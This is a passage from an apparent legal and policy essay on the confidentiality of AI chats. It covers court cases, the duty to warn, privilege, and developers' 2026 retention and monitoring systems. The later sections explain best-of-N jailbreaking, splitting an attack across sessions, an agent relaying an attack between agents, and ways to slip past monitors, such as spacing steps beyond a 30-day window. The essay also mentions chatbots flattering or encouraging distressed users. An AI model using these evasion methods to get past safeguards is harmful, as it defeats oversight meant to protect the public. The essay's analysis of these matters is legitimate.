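| Defective product | The system counts as a product, and its design was unreasonably dangerous | Small, because the claim concerns the design |

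Design claims do not require anyone at the company to have read a particular chat. A plaintiff can rely on the developer's test results, complaints from other clients, published research, or new tests of the same model. A plaintiff could also use OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update, almost all of which the company could have written without opening a client's conversation. The account would not prove that GPT-4o harmed anyone in Tumbler Ridge, but it makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot encouraging a distressed client. Christakis and Swire accept that plaintiffs could probably still argue that a sealed developer "should have known". They conclude that accountability would have to move to the design stage, when the company decides what the model and its classifiers refuse.

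The second premise fits Tumbler Ridge well. The flag, the review and the alleged recommendation are the core of the case for failure to warn, and none of them would exist if OpenAI had not been monitoring conversations. But records can also help a defendant. OpenAI relies on the chat history to say that the messages never mentioned the school and that use had dropped, and it could have made neither point if it had sealed the service. Good records might also protect a company that carefully considered a referral and reasonably rejected it.

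Sealing would remove most of the company's knowledge of conversations, as the third premise assumes, though clients could still report them. A classifier inside the enclave might recognise a threat and make the assistant refuse without any person learning of it. Courts would then have to decide whether a company "knows" what its sealed software has detected. A plaintiff could also argue that sealing was a careless design choice, particularly in a service open to minors. The company would answer that sealing protects millions of clients from leaks and court orders, and courts have not yet settled that dispute.

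In design cases, sealing would help the developer mainly by removing evidence. Plaintiffs need the system's answers to prove that those answers contributed to a particular death. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone. If he had used a service like Incognito Chat, whose messages disappear by default, they might have had good evidence that the model was dangerous but no record of what it told their son. A client-held log that relatives could open after a death would preserve that record without letting the developer read it, although some clients would not want their relatives to have it.

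A developer that can't see what its assistant tells clients may take longer to fix a fault, and more people may be harmed as a result. Sealing the conversations could therefore protect the developer from one suit over a failure to warn but expose it to many over a defective design.

### The therapist's duty to warn

OpenAI denies any duty to warn. On 29 October Mark Stacey, the husband of one of the victims, put an opposing analogy to the court, based on Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

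The common law usually imposes no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. In 1976 California's Supreme Court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed the rule by statute. A psychotherapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

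OpenAI's lawyers argue that the same standard should not apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). This is a strong reading of the statute. But the 1976 court reasoned from the relationship rather than the licence, and many people now turn to chatbots for emotional support. A court could find that a company that invites people to confide in its chatbot has taken on part of the responsibility that comes with those confidences.

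Even if the duty applied, the plaintiffs might struggle to meet its threshold. A therapist whose patient talked about gun violence without indicating a victim might not be liable in California. If the messages never mentioned the school, the families would have to find some other identifiable victim in them. OpenAI's published rule does not require an identifiable victim, but it does require an imminent risk, which the California statute does not.

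The practical differences between a therapist and ChatGPT are larger. A therapist may have a few dozen patients, knows their names and histories, and can ask what a remark meant. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, including novelists, gamers, anxious people and people making jokes. Someone reviewing a flagged chat sees only text, and may not know the writer's real name or whether they own a gun. Attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier would mostly flag harmless people. ChatGPT could ask follow-up questions, as a therapist would, but it would then be questioning its own clients on behalf of the police.

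The Tarasoff judges also disagreed about candour. Justice William Clark warned in dissent that patients would avoid treatment, or hold back in it, if they knew that a therapist might report them, and that more violence could follow. The same could happen with chatbots. Edmonds, by contrast, asked whether OpenAI had feared "losing the illusion of anonymity with your users". If that anonymity is an illusion, a published reporting rule would at least let clients know that their conversations could be reported.

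### Should referral to the police be mandatory?

In the United States, companies mostly decide for themselves when to contact the police. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* traces the governing rule to a decades-old emergency-disclosure framework meant for email and messaging. The framework, an exception in the Stored Communications Act, permits disclosure in an emergency but does not require it. It is unclear whether the exception applies to chatbots, because Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. The study adds that the public can see almost nothing of the companies' criteria, referral numbers or error rates.

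Supporters of mandatory referral object to leaving these decisions to a company with money at stake. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that nobody examines the safety systems except those who profit from the technology. A legal duty would apply the same threshold to every company and make it harder for managers to overrule investigators for commercial reasons, whether or not that happened in this case. The police can also check things that a reviewer can't, such as whether a person has weapons or has threatened anyone before.

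Opponents can point to the harm that a mistaken referral may cause. The same study lists an armed police call-out in Strasbourg alongside the two shootings as an example of what is at stake. A police visit could endanger someone in a mental health crisis or humiliate a novelist. A company that faced penalties for missed threats but not for false alarms would have good reason to refer almost everything, and the police might then overlook the serious cases. A client set on violence could also switch to a model on their own machine, where no company would see the conversation.

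It is also hard to know how many attacks referrals would prevent. British Columbia's claim about one telephone call assumes that the RCMP would have investigated in June 2025 and found grounds to act, and that their action would still have been effective eight months later. That is possible, but OpenAI's knowledge of the chats does not establish it.

A duty to report would also affect whether companies seal their services. If the duty covered only threats a company knew about, companies could easily avoid it by sealing their services. If it required companies to look for threats, it would effectively prohibit services like Incognito Chat and Confer, unless software inside the enclave could release a flagged conversation to the police. Clients would then have to trust that software with the decision the plaintiffs say OpenAI's managers got wrong, and nobody could review the decision before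 the conversation left the enclave.

A more modest rule would apply only to services whose operators already read flagged conversations. Those operators would have to refer cases that a trained reviewer judged to meet a published threshold, report how many they referred, and let an outside body examine a sample of decisions, including decisions not to refer. Christakis has supported transparency reports and external review of the criteria. Such a rule would have given an outsider a chance to question OpenAI's June 2025 decision before anyone was hurt. It would have done less about ChatGPT's answers, unless the outside body also had to read them.

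## United States v. Heppner: when courts can obtain conversations with an AI

The Tumbler Ridge conversations will become public because a judge refused to keep them sealed. Courts can also let prosecutors use such conversations against the client who had them. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, allowed prosecutors to read what a fraud defendant had asked Claude about his defence. Rakoff (2026) wrote that whether prosecutors could obtain such conversations appeared to be a new question in the United States.

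### What Heppner asked and how prosecutors got it

Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, an executive of GWG Holdings, with defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the arguments he might make about the facts and the law. His lawyers had not suggested this. He typed in some information he had learned from them, and later shared the reports with them.

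When FBI agents arrested Heppner in November 2025, they searched his home under a warrant and took documents and electronic devices. About 31 of the documents recorded his exchanges with Claude. Prosecutors agreed not to read these until Rakoff decided whether they were privileged.

Anthropic therefore played no part in handing over the text. If Heppner had used a sealed service, the agents would have found the same copies in his home. Disappearing messages, like those in Incognito Chat, would have left less behind, but Heppner wanted the reports for his lawyers and would have had to save them somewhere.

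### Three grounds for refusing privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these requirements, and perhaps all three:

1. Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the claim by itself.
2. The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said that the company collected questions and answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
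3. Heppner did not consult Claude to obtain legal advice. Rakoff called this a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant sometimes does. But he had acted on his own, so he would have had to show that he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any.

Prosecutors obtained the evidence for the disclaimer by asking Claude whether it could give legal advice. It answered, "I'm not a lawyer and can't provide formal legal advice or recommendations". This resembled a test purchase, but a poor one, because it showed how Claude responds to a direct question about its role, whereas Heppner had used it to produce reports on his defence. His documents would be better evidence of how Claude treats a client who wants legal help. Nobody in the case had any reason to ask whether Claude's analysis was sound,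 because the dispute was only about what Heppner had done.

Heppner's lawyers also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument because the lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. He added in a footnote that Heppner had waived any privilege over information from his lawyers when he typed it into Claude. By that reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a chatbot for an explanation may lose protection for its contents.

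Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists several situations the ruling leaves open: use at a lawyer's direction, tools that are not open to the public, and services with different privacy policies. Akin Gump's *SDNY Rules Communications with a Public Generative AI Platform Are Not Protected* suggests that businesses ask whether zero data retention would give them a stronger argument. Sealed processing should strengthen that argument further because it addresses most of the court's second ground, but it does not address the first, since a sealed chatbot is still not a lawyer.

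### People who represent themselves

Several courts have protected chats with an AI, but in cases where the person had no lawyer. About a week before Rakoff's written opinion, a federal court in Michigan held in Warner v. Gilbarco that a self-represented litigant's exchanges with ChatGPT were work product. A federal court in Colorado took the same view in March, in Morgan v. V2X. Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, point out that the Colorado court may not have needed to rule so broadly, since the opposing party had only asked which AI program the litigant used.

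In June a judge blocked a subpoena sent directly to OpenAI, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*. Alpha Tech Lending had sought the ChatGPT prompts, uploaded files and answers of its opponent, Recchio, who was representing himself. It wanted to examine the basis and accuracy of his claims. Recchio called this a "fishing expedition" that would expose his research, drafts and strategy, and the judge agreed that the work-product doctrine protected them.

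These rulings do not directly contradict Rakoff's, because they concern work product rather than attorney-client privilege, and a person without a lawyer has to do the preparation a lawyer would do. But the combined result is odd, since someone without a lawyer may have more protection for the same conversation than someone with one.

Part of the disagreement predates chatbots. Roth and Wexler note that one federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held decades ago that material a client prepares can never be work product. In 2017 a judge in Alabama applied the same rule and refused to protect notes that a defendant had emailed to himself for a discussion with his lawyers. Those courts would deny work-product protection to a client's notes whether the client wrote them in a notebook or with Claude.

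### The warrant to OpenAI in United States v. Kim

Prosecutors accuse Richard Kim, a former chief executive, of misappropriating investors' money. They sought his ChatGPT prompts from the operator, through a warrant to OpenAI. The court reporter Matthew Russell Lee (2026) wrote in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* that Kim's lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to quash the warrant on 15 June 2026. The lawyers said that it was too broad and that the results would reveal work product and the substance of their talks with Kim. Schofield told OpenAI to hand over nothing until she had decided, and on 22 June she denied the motion.

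Roth and Wexler cite the denial as an example of the general rule that a privilege does not stop the government from seizing material under a valid warrant but can limit what investigators may read afterwards. A court may appoint a neutral lawyer to remove privileged documents, or prosecutors may give that job to a separate team. Kim could therefore lose the argument about the warrant and still claim that particular chats were privileged. But by then OpenAI would already have handed over the chats, and his protection would depend on the reviewers sorting them correctly.

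The operator's ability to read the chats was decisive in *Kim* but made no difference in *Heppner*. If OpenAI had been unable to read Kim's chats, the warrant would have produced little besides account records, and prosecutors would have had to look for copies on Kim's devices.

### The order to keep deleted chats

Heppner and Kim were defendants in their own cases, but the copyright suit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023 affected ChatGPT users who had no connection with it. One issue was how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles in its answers, so those answers were evidence.

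On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered clients of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and firms that built products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had to keep even chats that clients had deleted. It did not have to keep chats from the Enterprise and Edu versions. Firms with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their data.

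MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who refused in June to lift the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order therefore also preserved chats that users had deleted for unrelated reasons, such as to keep an illness private.

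OpenAI said that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. It stored the retained chats separately and let only a small legal and security team open them. Its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that OpenAI also had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged.

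It is disputed whether OpenAI obeyed. In a July brief, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that the company took no steps to comply and kept deleting chats. They asked the court for sanctions, which *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) described as an escalation of the dispute.

### What the publishers received

The publishers got only part of the archive. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. By July they were asking for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed. In October OpenAI proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' articles. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

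In *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the lawyer Andrew R. Lee (2026) explains that unrelated chats mattered because OpenAI's defence is fair use, which depends partly on whether its product harms the market for the original works. A broad sample of answers could help show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for newspapers. Stein acknowledged that clients had sincere privacy interests. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order adequately protected those interests.

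In December OpenAI produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing books and articles.

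The 20 million conversations seem to have come from chats that OpenAI kept routinely to let clients return to them, to investigate abuse, and to improve its models. They were probably not the chats saved under the preservation order, because the publishers' original request covered December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not giving anyone the deleted chats it had held since April. Users who had asked ChatGPT about unrelated subjects, such as ibuprofen, had not agreed to let their chats be used as evidence about the market for journalism.

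Six weeks after Stein ruled on newspapers' access to anonymised chats, Rakoff cited the ruling for the view that people lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to an AI platform that keeps them in the normal course of business. The ruling thus helped to justify reading one defendant's plans for his own trial.

The case gave outsiders a very large sample of what an AI system had told its clients. If ChatGPT seriously confirmed people's false beliefs as often as Claude did in Anthropic's study, 20 million conversations would contain about 15,000 examples. But the publishers' lawyers are looking for copied journalism, so nobody is checking the medical advice, even though clients have lost some privacy. OpenAI has also set access controls to stop the lawyers from copying material irrelevant to the suit.

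In the brief, the News Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI had tools for searching ChatGPT conversations for their articles, and a set of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed, while it told the court that no such search was practical. OpenAI said in 2025 that the tool the publishers had identified did not do what they wanted. If the publishers are right, OpenAI had studied a fault in its system's answers and kept the results to itself. The publishers say they learned the details only when the court made an OpenAI witness testify a second time.

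### The debate on an "AI privilege"

Sam Altman called for something like an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order. He wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay that Rakoff cited, the law professor Robbins rejects the comparison. He says a recognised privilege has four elements: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of secrecy on the person who hears the confidence, a protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. He argues that a chatbot has no licence to lose and that its operator can rewrite the terms of service. Courts would struggle to sort billions of conversations by purpose, and litigants could hide embarrassing material by passing it through a chatbot. Robbins also fears that a privilege would protect companies from scrutiny more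 than it would protect clients. He would prefer statutes, backed by independent audits, that limit how long operators keep sensitive chats and what they do with them.

A legislature could supply the missing duties by imposing them on the company that runs the software, since software itself cannot owe anyone a duty. The statutes Robbins recommends would create several such duties, and the legislature could reserve the privilege for services that complied. His fear about companies depends on who would hold the privilege. If it belonged to the client, as it does with lawyers, a client harmed by bad advice could waive it and sue. His point about evidence is harder to answer, because nobody has shown that people need a privilege before they will speak frankly to a chatbot.

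Roth and Wexler think existing law, properly applied, would already protect some conversations with chatbots. Courts have long protected a client's exchanges with an interpreter or other helper if they were "necessary, or at least highly useful" for getting advice from a lawyer, whether the client or the lawyer chose the helper. Some clients could meet this test by showing they used a chatbot to organise their story before meeting their lawyer. Roth and Wexler add that the federal rules on work product expressly include documents the parties make themselves. They concede that Heppner might have lost anyway, because his chats may not have been necessary.

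They worry most about people who cannot get adequate legal help. Public defenders in San Francisco were so overloaded that they risked jail for contempt rather than take more cases. A defendant with no lawyer may have to assess a plea offer, choose a jury and prepare cross-examinations alone. If he plans this with a chatbot, prosecutors might read his strategy before the trial, which they could not do if a lawyer had written the same prompts.

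The necessity test still applies only when the chatbot is helping a lawyer. A tenant without a lawyer can rely only on the work-product doctrine, which covers preparation for a real or expected case. It would not protect her if she asked a chatbot, before any dispute began, whether she could safely withhold rent, even though early advice might have kept her out of court. Roth and Wexler's argument is strong for people already in litigation but much weaker for others who use a chatbot instead of a lawyer.

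Commentators also disagree about what kind of thing a chatbot is. Some critics of *Heppner* compare Claude to a notepad or a word processor. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on the ground that generative AI acts as a conversation partner. Roth and Wexler agree that a chatbot is more than a notepad, since people use it to gain expertise, but they do not think this settles the matter.

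*AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, shifts attention from legal doctrine to how AI services are designed. It is hard to justify keeping chats from a court while the operator may examine them for training or advertising, so a credible privilege might also have to bar the operator from reading them. A company that builds its service so that it cannot read chats has nothing to hand over, so clients need not wait for a new law. The preservation order supports this argument because it did not affect firms with zero data retention.

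*Heppner* is the best counterexample, since the agents found the text at the client's home. The Center accepts that a copy on the client's device and anything that leaves the sealed system can still be obtained, and that companies could weaken their safeguards under government pressure or for business reasons. Unlike a legal right, which a client can enforce against a court or a prosecutor, a technical barrier lasts only as long as the operator maintains it and the government permits it.

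### What each protection keeps out

The table compares a privilege on an ordinary service with sealed processing where no privilege applies.

| Who wants the text | Privilege on an ordinary service | Sealed processing without a privilege |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's staff | Can read it | Cannot read it |
| Prosecutors with a warrant to the operator | Can seize it, but cannot use the privileged parts | Get nothing readable |
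| Agents who search the client's home | Can seize it, but cannot use the privileged parts | Can use whatever the client saved |
| An opponent who demands it from the client in a lawsuit | The client can refuse | The client must usually hand over relevant text that still exists |

A client could have both a privilege and sealed processing, but the two affect oversight of the advice differently. Sealed processing rules out studies like Anthropic's, while an operator whose clients had only a privilege could still run them. A privilege also leaves clients exposed to the operator. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users allege, in a proposed class action, that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. If the allegation is true, keeping the chats out of court would not stop the reviewers from reading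 them.

### How professions combine secrecy with accountability

Lawyers and doctors also give advice in private, and no regulator routinely reads it. Society relies on other checks instead. A lawyer has to qualify before practising, owes the client loyalty, and can face discipline or a lawsuit after bad advice. The lawyer also remembers the advice and usually keeps a file. Some of these checks would suit an AI service better than others.

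A regulator could license an AI service to give medical or legal advice, but the service can change much faster than a licensed lawyer does. OpenAI changed GPT-4o for its clients in two days. A useful licence would therefore have to cover a particular model with particular instructions, and the operator would need new approval for any change that might affect the advice.

A duty of loyalty is possible too, if it falls on the operator. A company can be a fiduciary, meaning someone bound to put the client's interests first, although Robbins is right that an AI system cannot, because it is not a legal person. The owner of the savings adviser described earlier could have a legal duty not to favour its own fund, but someone would still have to find out if it did.

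Discipline would work better for an AI service than for a profession in one respect, because correcting a model improves the advice every client gets, while striking off a bad lawyer helps only that lawyer's clients. But professional discipline usually begins with a complaint, and clients cannot complain about a bias they have not noticed. A bias in a widely used model could also affect millions of people, far more than a biased lawyer could mislead in one practice.

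Professional secrecy also has exceptions. Attorney-client privilege does not cover requests for help with a planned crime or fraud, and Roth and Wexler would apply the same exception to chatbots. A judge can decide afterward whether the exception applies, often by reading the disputed text in private. This is possible only if the text still exists, and a sealed service with disappearing messages may not have kept it. A therapist's duty to warn must be carried out before the harm occurs, so someone has to know of the threat.

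Attorney-client privilege also survives the client's death. If ChatGPT conversations had the same protection, Van Rootselaar's would have stayed privileged except where she sought help with a crime, and the families might never have learned how ChatGPT answered her. A legislature could avoid this with an exception for lawsuits about the advice, like the one that applies when a client sues a lawyer. The legislature would have to decide whether people harmed by advice given to someone else could also use it.

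## The 2026 dispute over data retention for business customers

Zero data retention kept some of OpenAI's business customers out of the preservation order. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own zero-retention arrangement for its most capable models because it wanted to keep a month of text to find attacks spread over many requests. Firms in regulated industries objected to an outside company keeping that text. By late November both developers had begun to introduce systems in which software examines the text without the developer's staff reading it.

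A business customer is the client when its own staff consult the model, but the operator when it builds a service for other people.

### From June to November

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company began on 9 June to keep prompts and answers from "covered models" for 30 days, wherever customers use them. These are Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models with similar abilities. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, especially around hacking and biology. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected firms with zero data retention, including those that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. They could keep zero retention only on models outside the rule, which included the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its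 data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

Many firms found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists their reasons. A firm that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audit. Some firms also handle privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and the law tightly limits who may see these. Their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that firms objected only to who would carry out the review.

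In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic called its data retention rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. It also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests, and said the system would let it keep offering zero data retention. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted that his company was working on monitoring that would run on customers' own infrastructure, as The Stack reported.

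Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. More than 100 customers had helped design it, including eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group to which the security chiefs of the largest US banks belong. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention, though Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to their own internal business applications. The company thus suspended retention for some of its largest customers a few weeks after calling it essential. It may have judged that firms it knew well posed little risk for a few months, or it may have yielded to commercial pressure, or both.

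OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, four days after its shares began trading. On 25 November Sam Altman announced a small test of Private Inference, which would hide text from OpenAI even while the model processes it.

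### Why single exchanges are not enough

A program that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack even if it judges every exchange correctly. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A check on single exchanges would record mostly refusals, and each refusal would look like evidence that the safeguards work.

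Attackers can also divide a task into harmless-looking parts. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Suppose that one harmless account in 100 asks each of these three questions in a given month. If the questions were independent, only one harmless account in a million would ask all three, so any account that did would deserve a closer look. But security engineers ask all three as part of their jobs, so monitoring across sessions can distinguish an attacker from most clients but not from security engineers.

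Stolen credentials are another reason to look at more than one exchange. A thief using an employee's access key may send requests that each look ordinary, so that only a change in the account's behaviour reveals the theft. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also spread an attack across several agents and sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a September report by Anthropic on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

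These are good reasons for someone to keep the text for a while, but that doesn't have to be the developer, as Anthropic's later system shows. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic never explained why it needed 30 days. An attacker who waited five weeks between steps would never have two steps in the same 30-day window, though few attackers may be willing to wait that long.

### Three designs compared

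The table sets out the main differences between Anthropic's original rule, EFS and OpenAI's system.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that supplies Claude | In the customer's own cloud storage | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | The customer |
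| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer, and Anthropic without the text | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only category and severity |
| Who at the developer may read flagged text | A small group of approved reviewers | Nobody | Nobody, except for images that may show child sexual abuse |
| What happens if the customer disputes an alert | Both sides can consult the same text | The customer reviews the text and reports its finding | The customer can choose to share text with OpenAI |

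Suppose a thief steals a bank engineer's access key and uses it to ask Houze's three questions in three sessions over a week. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic holds all three conversations. Its automated systems compare them and flag the account. An approved reviewer can then open the text, and the system records that access in a log that reviewers cannot suppress or change. The reviewer can read the three conversations together and might see from the wording that the person asking does not know the bank's systems. Anthropic can keep flagged text for longer than 30 days.

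The bank can check some of this if it supplies its own encryption key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the bank's cloud provider then logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. The bank can see when Anthropic used the key, but not whether the reviewer judged the text fairly. An outside overseer would have to ask Anthropic for its access log. A court could order Anthropic to hand over the conversations.

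EFS would handle the same theft in five steps, according to Pogorelec and to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*:

1. Anthropic transfers each prompt and answer to the bank's cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy.
2. The bank keeps the text there, encrypted under its own keys.
3. Anthropic's monitoring software scans the stored text. If the bank buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the software and the text stays in its environment.
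4. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations, but none of the text.
5. The bank's security staff review the conversations and report back to Anthropic.

Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, adds details from Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models. The bank still has to keep the text for 30 days, and the software does occasional 15-minute scans. Anthropic also receives an alert but has no access to the related data. In September the company had said only that the alerts went directly to the customer, so it either added its own copy later or left it out of the announcement.

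It is less clear how the bank's staff would read a flagged conversation. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's documentation, that EFS stores the records in a protected form that the customer's staff cannot read directly. This may be because the records can include the model's reasoning, which developers often hide to make a model harder to copy. A bank that keeps its own ordinary logs could presumably look up the flagged conversations there. Without such logs, its staff might receive an alert but have no way to judge it.

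Holding the keys also gives the bank less control than it seems to, because the software has to decrypt the text to scan it. Anthropic says that only automated systems, run by it or the cloud company, can reach the content. That would be technically guaranteed if the software ran in an enclave that the bank could check by remote attestation, but with only ordinary access rules the bank would be relying on another promise. The bank's audit log should record that the software opened the store, but it would not show what the software was scanning for, and a regulator would need the bank's cooperation to inspect even that log.

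Storing each customer's text separately also makes some attacks harder to detect. A thief with keys from three banks could ask one question through each, and a scan confined to one bank's storage would find a single ordinary question. Anthropic could compare alerts from different customers, but these questions might not trigger any.

OpenAI's design relies on software that reports little to the company. In an August preview, OpenAI said that automated systems would compare related interactions and that the customer would receive the full alert. OpenAI would learn only the category of activity and its severity, and would use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer could then investigate in its own systems and share text with OpenAI if it wanted to appeal. Because the law requires reports of apparent child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual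 review even from customers with zero data retention.

Such a signal can carry very little of a conversation. With ten categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take 40 forms, which fit in six bits, fewer than the eight usually used to store a single letter. The label could still be sensitive, since a biology alert from a drug company might hint at an unannounced project. The customer also has to trust that the software sends nothing else.

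At first, outsiders had little to check that against. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical detail was not public, and OpenAI promised a white paper for September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment and its safeguards and monitoring systems. If their work covers Private Safety Processing, they could run planted conversations through it and see exactly what it outputs.

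By November the two companies' systems were more alike than their announcements suggested. Both let the customer keep the text and the keys, and both give the developer an alert without the text. They now differ mostly in who has to act. Anthropic relies on the customer to investigate and report back, while OpenAI has said it will use the label to decide on enforcement itself.

### Private Inference

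EFS and Private Safety Processing govern what happens to text after the model has answered. The developer's servers still handle the question in readable form while the model is working. OpenAI intends Private Inference to protect the question during that stage.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI introduced private inference at its developer event on 29 September as part of a business package called Private Intelligence. The model runs in an enclave, an arrangement broadly similar to WhatsApp's. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, interprets the package, together with EFS, as a shift from promising not to look at customer data to building systems that make looking impossible.

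Outsiders could not yet judge that claim. At the time of the November announcement, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the names of the test customers, the launch date or the price, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. Trail of Bits found serious flaws in Meta's system by examining this kind of technical detail. The project's leader also said that OpenAI was still acquiring enough suitable hardware to expand the test.

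A service that combined Private Inference with Private Safety Processing would have to run the monitoring software out of OpenAI's sight as well. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in a talk summarized in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. The developer has to update the monitor often because attackers change their methods. Each update changes the software's fingerprint, and someone outside the company has to check that the new version does not report more than the old one. If that check is slow, the customer must choose between an outdated monitor and an unchecked one.

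### The arithmetic of false alarms

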